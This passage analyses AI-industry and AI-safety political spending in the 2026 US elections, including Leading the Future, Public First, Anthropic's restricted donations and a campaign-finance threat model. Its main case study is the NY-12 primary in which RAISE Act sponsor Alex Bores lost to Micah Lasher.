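The AI donors copied this openly. Sludge (2025), a news site that covers money in politics, noted that the new network, Leading the Future, had the same structure of super PACs and non-profits as Fairshake and shared a staff member with it. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake and had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital campaign firm.

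The launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but OpenAI is not on the list, so accounts that call this OpenAI's super PAC overstate the company's role. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

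Leading the Future also threatened in the announcement to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, "and those who support that agenda". Its super PACs would spend in both primaries and general elections, "aiming to reshape the political environment around innovation policy", and its non-profits would publish scorecards of legislators. The announcement named no bill or legislator, so potential sponsors of AI safety bills had to work out whether the threat applied to them. It soon became clear that it applied to Alex Bores in New York.

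Leading the Future raises the money and passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) shows why the network keeps them apart. In ads that didn't mention AI, Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A single committee that ran both ads would have had little credibility with either set of voters.

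According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The group said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By the eve of the November election, the federal filings that Koltai examined showed $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The group's own figure is probably higher because it covers affiliates that don't report to the FEC, such as a state committee in Florida.

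One of those affiliates is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that runs issue advertisements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring and seemed ready to target politicians who wanted states to regulate AI. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that the network began a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a national AI policy that would override state laws. The Senate had rejected a version of that idea less than five months earlier.

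The recipients of the super PACs' spending are also hard to identify. In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges that Think Big and American Mission route nearly all their payments through shell companies, unlawfully hiding the real recipients. If the allegation is true, this conceals which consultants and advertising firms worked for the network, but not how much the network spent or which candidates it spent it on.

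Innovation Council Action, a separate group with similar aims, is also a 501(c)(4). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, backs it. The group plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose.

### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees instead of joining Leading the Future. In July 2025, the month of the Senate vote, it moved $20 million into a committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California. It announced the committee in late August, on the same day Leading the Future's launch made the news. Meta told CalMatters the money would help elect state candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry". In September it added a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, to oppose state AI laws across the country.

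Both committees depend on Meta, so its management decides what they do. Their purpose is harder to determine than Leading the Future's, because Meta has many disputes with state legislators besides AI safety bills. It runs social networks, and the Tech Oversight Project linked Meta's new committees to a California bill on chatbots for children. Meta may oppose a legislator over any of these issues, so it would be wrong to count all $20 million as money against AI safety bills.

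Meta also shares some allies with the other network. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to the committee California Leads. Its only other donor is SV Angel, the investment firm of Conway, who also backs Leading the Future.

### Public First and its three super PACs

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that wants stronger AI safeguards. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It also copied Fairshake's structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC raises money for both. Koltai found that these super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience, in ads that did not mention AI.

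| Network | Super PAC for Democratic races | Super PAC for Republican races | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big, $20 million | American Mission, $20 million | Build American AI |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy, $19.4 million | Defending Our Values, $8.2 million | Public First Action |

Each sum is the amount a super PAC had received from the rest of its network, according to the filings Koltai examined just before the election. The two sides had almost equal amounts to spend among Democrats, but Leading the Future had more than twice as much as the other side to spend among Republicans.

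Public First is less transparent than Leading the Future, because most of its money enters through its non-profit, while Leading the Future's enters through a super PAC. On 30 June 2026, Public First said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from other donors. In April, Anthropic was the non-profit's only publicly named donor. Critics of Leading the Future often complain about dark money, but the complaint applies at least as well to Public First.

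### Whether Anthropic's money may be used in elections

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, Reuters reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In its statement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, not that it would back candidates. But Anthropic mentioned no restriction on the gift, and it complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Reporters could easily conclude that it was answering Leading the Future with the same kind of spending.

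In a later correction, an Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter Transformer that the company had barred the use of its gift in federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). On 21 July the company gave another $20 million and stated in writing that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

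The later statement is the best evidence of the terms, since Anthropic set them and the wording leaves little doubt. It is also consistent with the group's accounts. Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its super PACs by the election, which the $60 million from other donors could easily cover. But the restriction limits less than it appears to, because if Public First Action would have paid for staff and public education anyway, Anthropic's $40 million frees other donors' money for campaigns. The restriction limits election spending only if the group receives more restricted money than it wanted to spend on education.

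It also does not bind the people who work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). The committee raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and passed on $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy. So Anthropic did not pay for Public First's election advertisements, but its money and its people had some connection to them.

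### The networks' defence of their aims

Leading the Future denies that it opposes regulation. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the group said its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and protects children, users and communities. Moffatt and Vlasto have described the network as a "counterforce" to people who want to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that bad policy could make the United States lose its lead in AI, and economic strength and national security with it.

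The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit. Companies offer the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in them. The complaint is weaker for AI safety bills than for AI laws in general. California's and New York's bills covered only the largest developers, which can afford lawyers, and New York's legislature adopted California's thresholds.

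Public First's supporters also want a national law. Anthropic wrote in February that it backs a "robust" federal framework but opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a federal law should require and whether states may act in the meantime. Leading the Future has been vague about the requirements, and its launch announcement listed no duties that a national rule would place on developers. Its donors had also supported a ban on state laws that came with no national rule, so it is reasonable to doubt how strong a framework they want.

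Anthropic says its policy proposals are not for its own benefit, because they would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. It also says they would spare smaller developers. The proposals as written would do both. But rules can still help a company that supports them. Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law, and its rivals complained that the law helped it.

### How money can influence lawmakers without being spent

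A donor who wants to discourage AI safety bills doesn't have to attack every sponsor. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) explains why, starting from the puzzle of how little industries spend on politics compared with what they seem to get. In 1998, the federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to American sugar producers, while the industry's political contributions over that two-year election cycle totalled $2.8 million.

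Most earlier theories treated a contribution as a deal between a donor and the candidate who receives it. Chamon and Kaplan's model adds the opposing candidate. Two candidates compete for a seat, and one interest group wants a favour that voters dislike. The group first announces what it will pay, depending on what *both* candidates promise. The candidates then choose their positions at the same time. They care only about winning, and the group cares only about its favour and its money, not about who wins.

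The deciding voter chooses candidate A if

*b* + *ε* + *W*(*τ*A) − *W*(*τ*B) + *m*A − *m*B > 0

Here *b* is A's built-in advantage with voters, *ε* is luck, and *m* is the money behind each candidate. *τ* is how much each candidate supports the favour, and *W*(*τ*) is how voters react to that support. *W*(*τ*) is zero when a candidate gives no support and becomes more negative as support increases.

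Suppose the group offers A a contribution of *m*A for supporting the favour, and threatens to give a larger sum, *M*, to B if A refuses. If A agrees, A's standing changes by *W*(*τ*A) + *m*A. If A refuses, it changes by −*M*. A will therefore agree as long as

votes lost by supporting the favour ≤ money received + money threatened

with votes and money measured on the same scale. A threatened dollar counts for as much as a real one, but the group gets to keep it.

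In an example from Chamon and Kaplan, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to the opponent if the candidate refuses to support it. The stronger candidate then gives the group as much support as $12,000 would have bought without the threat. The weaker candidate receives nothing but still gives support worth another $8,000, because refusing would raise the rival's contribution from $2,000 to $10,000. The group gets $20,000 worth of influence in total, though contribution records would show only $2,000.

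In the model, once the group gives money to one candidate, it can no longer use that money to threaten the other. When either candidate might win, the group therefore does best to pay neither and threaten both. It pays only when one candidate is a clear favourite, so visible spending can be lowest in the races where the threat is most effective.

An interest group can also use one reserve to threaten many people. The sugar industry's 17 PACs had $800,000 left over in 1998. The industry would only need to spend that money where someone defied it, so if every winner of a House race feared the whole sum, the combined threat would be $348 million. Contribution limits made the real threat smaller, but Chamon and Kaplan still estimated it at 40 times what those PACs gave to House candidates. Because the limits don't apply to independent expenditures, Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 court rulings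 to increase interest groups' influence, and thought the largest groups might spend less as a result.

Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That would pay for three campaigns the size of Fairshake's against Porter, but far more than three legislators could worry about being targeted. The reserve may have been larger by the eve of the election. Koltai's figures give $125 million received and about $52 million paid out, which would leave about $73 million if both figures refer to the same account.

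Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on House races from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave substantial shares of their money to each party hardly ever gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest contests, such overlapping gifts made up only 7.4 per cent of the total, while standard theories predicted nearly 100 per cent. The same PACs gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races. Both results fit the theory they were testing, but neither is direct evidence of a threat. A PAC might avoid giving to both candidates simply because neither would be grateful.

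The theory can also explain too much. If heavy spending is evidence of influence, and light spending is evidence of a threat so effective that nobody had to spend, then no amount of spending could count against the claim that money matters. An industry that nobody fears would also spend little and get little, so only legislators' behaviour can distinguish it from an industry whose threat works.

The model differs from the AI networks' situation in other ways. It has only one interest group, so no other group can defend a candidate who is attacked. It leaves out primaries, where Chamon and Kaplan note that interest groups often punish incumbents. The ban on coordination also prevents a super PAC from privately offering candidates terms, although it can publicly announce whom it will oppose. In the model, the group always carries out its threats. In practice, attacking a legislator whose bill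 has already become law is expensive and doesn't repeal the law, so the main reason to do it is to convince the next legislator that the threat is real.

### A lawmaker's calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, purely as an illustration. A state legislator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. Keeping her seat is worth 100 points to her, and sponsoring the bill is worth 10. If a super PAC attacks her, her chance of re-election falls by 30 percentage points, so an attack would cost her 30 points on average. She should sponsor the bill if

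value of sponsoring > chance of an attack × expected loss if attacked

| Situation | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss | Sponsors the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The super PAC rarely attacks anyone | 20% | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| It has promised to attack sponsors | 50% | 30 | 15 | No |
| It has promised, but its last attack failed badly | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| It has promised, but a rival fund will defend her | 50% | 15 | 7.5 | Yes |

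In the second row, the super PAC gets what it wants without buying an advertisement. The lawmaker's break-even point is a one-in-three chance of an attack, so the super PAC doesn't have to make an attack certain or even likely.

A legislator's decision to sponsor an AI bill also depends on what her colleagues do. Suppose the super PAC can afford to attack only two legislators. If ten of them sponsor AI bills, each has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, and all ten should go ahead. If she is the only sponsor, she is almost certain to be attacked and should drop the bill. All ten might want to sponsor a bill and still do nothing, because each is waiting for the others to go first.

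Legislators' individual circumstances matter more than the arithmetic. A legislator who has a very safe seat or is about to retire has little to lose. One who is leaving a state legislature to run for Congress is much more exposed, because few voters in the new district know the candidate yet and the first thing they hear may be an attack.

### Failed attacks and offers of protection

A super PAC that carries out its threat also shows how much damage it can do. If the target survives, other legislators will lower their estimate of the loss, as in the third row of the table. The super PAC will have spent its money and may be worse off than if it had attacked no one and left legislators guessing. One failure doesn't prove that the super PAC is weak, because the target may have been unusually strong. A very rich super PAC can also afford to lose several times before legislators stop worrying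 about it.

An attack can also help its target's side raise money. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June 2026, the month Bores lost his congressional primary. Its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour AI regulation, though they had an obvious interest in that explanation. If each attack brings in that much for the other side, a super PAC may defeat one legislator and still leave more money to defend the next.

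Public First has made protecting lawmakers its main selling point. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", an assurance suited to legislators who are afraid to go first. He also warned that the political risk now lay in ignoring the public's demand for safeguards. A Republican who votes for preemption might reasonably wonder whether Defending Our Values PAC will spend against them in the next primary. In July the group also announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

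Public First's promise to protect legislators only helps if they believe it, and its finances make that difficult. At the end of June its three super PACs together held about $2.1 million, against Leading the Future's $31.5 million. The rest of Public First's money was in its non-profit, whose balance, unlike a super PAC's, is not public. Some of that money came from Anthropic and could not be spent on election advertisements, and tax law limited how much of the rest could be. Legislators therefore had to take Public First's word for how much it could spend defending them.

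Support from an AI super PAC can also be a burden. In April, advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject Leading the Future's help, citing threats to jobs, harm to children and the power of a few technology companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. They may still be effective despite being unpopular, because voters can learn almost nothing about who is paying from names like Think Big and American Mission, and a candidate can lose to an advertisement about immigration or taxes as easily as to one about AI.

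## The 2026 primary against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act

Leading the Future first carried out its threat in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, which votes so heavily Democratic that the Democratic primary in effect chooses its member of Congress. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, by 41,940 votes to 37,637, or about 39 per cent to 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 per cent.

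### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalls a phone call on 16 November 2025 telling him that a super PAC had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. The next day, the two leaders of the super PAC, Leading the Future, announced the campaign publicly. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). By the group's own account, it opposed Bores because of his work on AI. Three weeks later, Bores writes, it raised its pledge to at least $10 million.

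The governor signed an amended RAISE Act about a month after the announcement, with most of the campaign still to come. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the amended one (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). It kept attacking Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

Bores thinks the network wanted to keep him from writing a similar law in Washington. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, doubted that one junior member of Congress would have much effect on federal AI rules. She told NPR that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

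Leading the Future's treatment of Lasher supports White's explanation. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to WYSU and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and he also supports a moratorium on new data centres. The network attacked only the candidate who had led the effort, although keeping supporters of AI safety bills out of the seat would have required opposing both men. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that lobbied against SB 1047, described the message as a warning to politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Campaigning against lead sponsors alone costs much less than campaigning against everyone who votes for a bill, and it could be just as effective, because every bill needs a sponsor.

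### What the advertisements said

Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, first campaigned on the issue it cared about, AI regulation. In an early ad, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was an odd message for Manhattan Democrats, and the super PAC soon turned to other messages.

By January 2026 the super PAC Think Big was running an ad that attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir had signed a contract to help the first Trump administration enforce immigration law, and Bores says he quit over it. He sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the ad contained false statements, but the super PAC refused to back down, according to City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among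 the donors to Leading the Future, the network that includes Think Big.

In June Think Big claimed that Bores was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The RAISE Act was the reason for the campaign, but neither this charge nor the one about Palantir concerned it. Fairshake had similarly attacked critics of cryptocurrency on unrelated issues.

Bores's allies ran ads about Think Big's donors. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*, describes a commercial break during the televised debate of 4 June in which three of the five ads were about Bores. Think Big's "bought and sold" ad came first. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores". The third presented Bores as a champion of the working class. Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, ran another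 ad about Think Big's donors.

The description of those donors was fair, since several have given heavily to Trump, but it was one-sided, because people with a stake in a different AI company were paying for much of Bores's own support. Some of that support was hard to recognise as advertising. The Verge Today (2026) reports that Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, with evidence suggesting a connection to another super PAC, You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

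### How Bores used the attacks

The attacks gave Bores an argument for his candidacy from the first day. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said in a 17 November press release that the attacks strengthened his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Bores later called the spending "a credential" and compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who had welcomed the hatred of the rich in 1936. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the group attacking Bores was secretly working with him, because it had given him a national platform.

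Bores also raised money from well beyond the district. By February he had collected $2.2 million, of which 16 per cent came from Manhattan, compared with 68 per cent of Lasher's money, according to City & State (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21, worth $57,500, from employees of OpenAI, whose president was funding the effort to defeat him.

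Bores's opponents attacked him over his outside support. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said his group had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds would spend millions to elect Bores. At the June debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters only half the story, because Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire were spending to elect him. Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation a dream come true for technology companies.

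Vlasto's prediction was partly self-fulfilling. Public First's Democratic arm made its first purchase for Bores, worth $450,000, in February, after Think Big had spent $1.1 million against him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Chris Larsen, the billionaire Lasher had in mind, said he got involved as a direct result of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Public First would probably have backed the RAISE Act's sponsor anyway, though perhaps with less money.

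### What the federal filings add up to

Six super PACs spent most of the outside money on Bores and Lasher.

| Super PAC | Main known funder | Aim | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | For Bores | About $13.15 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee | For Bores | At least $1.7 million |
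| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | About $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Somos PAC and others | Against Lasher | More than $3 million |

Published totals for the money behind Bores differ by several million dollars, mainly because reporters counted different groups. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two main networks together, which leaves this much for Public First:

$21.3 million − $8.15 million = about $13.15 million

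That agrees with the figure of roughly $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. NPR reports a higher total of more than $23 million for all groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. Subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $15 million for Bores, which probably includes spending by Dream NYC, a separate super PAC with ties to Anthropic, as well as Public First's.

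The largest figure for Bores is $19.26 million, from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. It evidently adds Larsen's super PAC:

$19.26 million − $13.15 million − $3.3 million = about $2.8 million

The remainder would come from Dream NYC and any smaller groups, which is plausible because Dream NYC (2026) had already reported $1.67 million by 10 June. Adding Think Big's $8.15 million to the $19.26 million gives the $27.4 million in many headlines. NPR also reports a total of more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups. The extra money may be Nuestro PAC's, but NPR does not list the groups it counted.

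Nuestro PAC's involvement is the hardest of the six to explain. It says it supports Latino interests, but no leading candidate in the race was Latino. Nuestro PAC (2026) reported $1.75 million of television and digital advertising about Lasher on 8 June. One of its donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) suggests that this spending may also have been part of the fight over AI. Nobody has shown that Schmidt's money was meant for this race.

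The source of most of Dream NYC's money was still unknown shortly before the vote. An Anthropic employee had given the group nearly $300,000, which was most of the funding it had disclosed by 20 June. But the group had spent more than five times the employee's contribution ten days earlier.

As far as the records show, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid for these ads, so headlines about a battle between the two companies exaggerate their direct part in the race. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, but he made his money in cryptocurrency and donated in his own name.

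The groups also spent almost two-thirds of the eventual $27.4 million in the last three weeks before the vote. Transformer's tracker had counted $9.67 million for and against Bores by 4 June. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) had reported $3.9 million by 9 June. Its total had reached $10.8 million by the day before the vote, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, and later filings account for the rest.

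### What the polls found

The public polls began in February, more than two months after Leading the Future named Bores as its target.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Paid for by | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | — | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
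| 25 February–2 March | GQR | George Conway's campaign | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | — | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | — | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | — | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | — | 26% | 23% | 14% | — |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | — | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | — | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |

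Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* identifies who paid for three of the four earliest polls. The sponsors had different interests, and their polls gave different results. Brad Carson of Public First cited his group's poll to say that Bores was leading, but the lead was a single point, with 30 per cent of voters undecided. Leading the Future's poll had Bores a distant third. The poll for Conway, another candidate and a lawyer and critic of Trump, also put Bores at 11 per cent. Conway's campaign had no obvious reason to help Leading the Future, but it did have a reason to make other candidates look weak. Campaigns and super PACs can also keep a poll private if they dislike the result.

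The polls show the same general trend. Schlossberg led most of the early ones and then fell back, while Bores and Lasher pulled ahead of the field. The last published poll, by Emerson, had Lasher two points ahead of Bores, well within its 4.8-point margin of error. Nobody published a poll during the final five weeks, when the super PACs did most of their spending.

### Four explanations for the result

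Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it is unclear whether its ads caused the loss. NOTUS counted the race among the network's first victories in a competitive election. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is about 2 per cent of everyone who voted, and $8 million of negative advertising could have moved that many people. Lasher also carried many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win, and part of that area is in Bores's own Assembly district. Bores's support did grow through the spring while the ads were running, but it might have grown faster without them.

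Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The public polls don't confirm that starting point, because the only one with Bores in single digits is from early February, more than two months after he became a target. If attacks alone had made him popular, some of the effect should have shown by then.

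There is better evidence for a weaker version of Calvin's argument. In March, Hart Research had Bores at 19 per cent. Early that month, his opponents had spent $1.95 million and his allied super PACs only about $600,000. If he really had risen by then, his allies' advertising can't have been the main cause, but the free publicity might have been. The attack also brought him money later. In outline:

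effect of the attack on Bores = publicity gained + support attracted − damage from the ads

Even if Think Big's ads worked as intended, the campaign against Bores could have helped him overall if enough of the $19 million supporting him came in response. Larsen says his $3.3 million did, but nobody knows how much of the rest did.

The Verge's reporting, in AInauten's summary, treats the contest as a draw. The polls are consistent with that. Lasher was two points ahead in mid-May and won by four, after the super PACs had spent many millions on both sides. But Bores's allies outspent Think Big by more than two to one, so the AI networks cancelled each other out only if attacks are much more effective per dollar than praise. The sides look more even once the other super PACs are included:

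money that could help Bores = $19.3 million + $3 million against Lasher = about $22 million

money that could help Lasher = $8.2 million + $10 million for Lasher = about $18 million

More than half of the second sum came from Bloomberg, the former mayor, whom Lasher used to work for, and Bloomberg's money had no evident connection with AI. The sums are also only a rough guide, because in a race with several candidates an attack on Bores or Lasher could send voters to Schlossberg.

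Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate for this electorate. He had spent years working for prominent New York politicians, including Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February (Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. In early March, prediction markets already gave him a large lead, although no public poll had him in front and less than a tenth of the eventual AI money had been spent. The bettors could have been wrong, but they evidently thought that a local politician with those endorsements would beat better-known rivals. Nadler's endorsement did not immediately lift Lasher in Schoen Cooperman's polls, which had him at 8 per cent just before it and 6 per cent about two weeks after, in samples of only 300 people.

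Voters may not have cared much about the dispute over AI. In a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. Manhattan Democrats who did care could choose between two candidates who had both put their names to the RAISE Act.

Lasher's endorsements and local connections probably explain more of the result than Think Big's ads do. The ads very likely made Bores better known, as reporters for NPR and the Associated Press thought. It is impossible to tell whether they lost him more votes than they won him. *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (Moore, 2026), written for NPR the morning after the vote, rightly leaves that question open.

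One race isn't enough to determine the attack's effect, because the attack, the money for Bores and the national news coverage all reached the same voters over the same months. There was no comparable race in which Bores wasn't attacked, and nobody randomly assigned which voters saw the ads. The race was also unusual. Bores was a former computer engineer who could talk about AI with authority, he ran in a wealthy district where Trump's donors are deeply unpopular, and his allies had $19 million to defend him. A little-known legislator in a swing district who faced the same $8 million attack with nobody to defend them might do far worse.

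### What each side claimed afterwards

In his statement after the vote, Bores said that "a handful of oligarchs" had spent more than $10 million to make an example of the race. The $10 million matches what he says Leading the Future pledged, but the group spent $8.15 million, according to the filings. He argued that the attempt had failed anyway. He said they had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had learned how ready people were to push back.

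A week before the vote he had been more worried. He warned in The Nation that if attack ads could keep him out of Congress, a "chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. He also wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, though he named neither the leaders nor the candidates. His warning is hard to reconcile with what he said after losing, when he had an obvious reason to deny that his defeat would frighten other lawmakers.

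Leading the Future said surprisingly little about the result. When asked, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. The group may also have had little to celebrate, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

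Before the vote, Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "We win either way". He had a point on policy, but Public First had spent $13 million because it preferred the RAISE Act's sponsor. Kovacevich thought the group had wanted to be able to say it had elected a leading champion of AI regulation, which it couldn't do after the sponsor lost.

Other legislators who want both AI safety laws and a seat in Congress could draw a more cautious lesson than any of these, which is to vote for the next bill but let someone else sponsor it. The RAISE Act's lead sponsor lost despite $19 million in support. The seat went to a co-sponsor who campaigned on housing and affordability and whom the AI industry's main super PAC did not target.

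## The other races of 2026 and what the results show

### Where the money went

The Manhattan primary was by far the AI networks' most expensive contest of 2026. Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to researcher Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites that total and notes that most of the money came early.

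Sledge found in federal records that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42 per cent of it on Bores. Sledge also compared the AI groups' spending with independent race ratings and found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and about $10 million by the end, mostly in safe seats.

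Other published totals look quite different. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million from groups that favour the AI industry and $21 million from groups that are sceptical of it. But Rouhandeh names only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from the sceptics, and Bores isn't one of them, so the count evidently leaves out the New York race. Adding the $27.4 million that AI groups spent there brings the two trackers close together:

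$29 million + $21 million + $27.4 million = about $77 million

The pro-industry groups in Rouhandeh's count spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The sceptics spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

Leading the Future spent most of its money supporting candidates. According to a July count by Citation Needed, White's newsletter, its three super PACs had spent $16.5 million on support, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Although Leading the Future had threatened everyone who supported strict AI laws, essentially all of that $8 million went to the campaign against one of them, Bores.

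It also had less in reserve than some earlier figures had indicated. Its network held $34 million in October and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Koltai's totals for money received and paid out seemed to leave about $73 million, so those totals probably covered different accounts. The $20 million would still pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

### Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina

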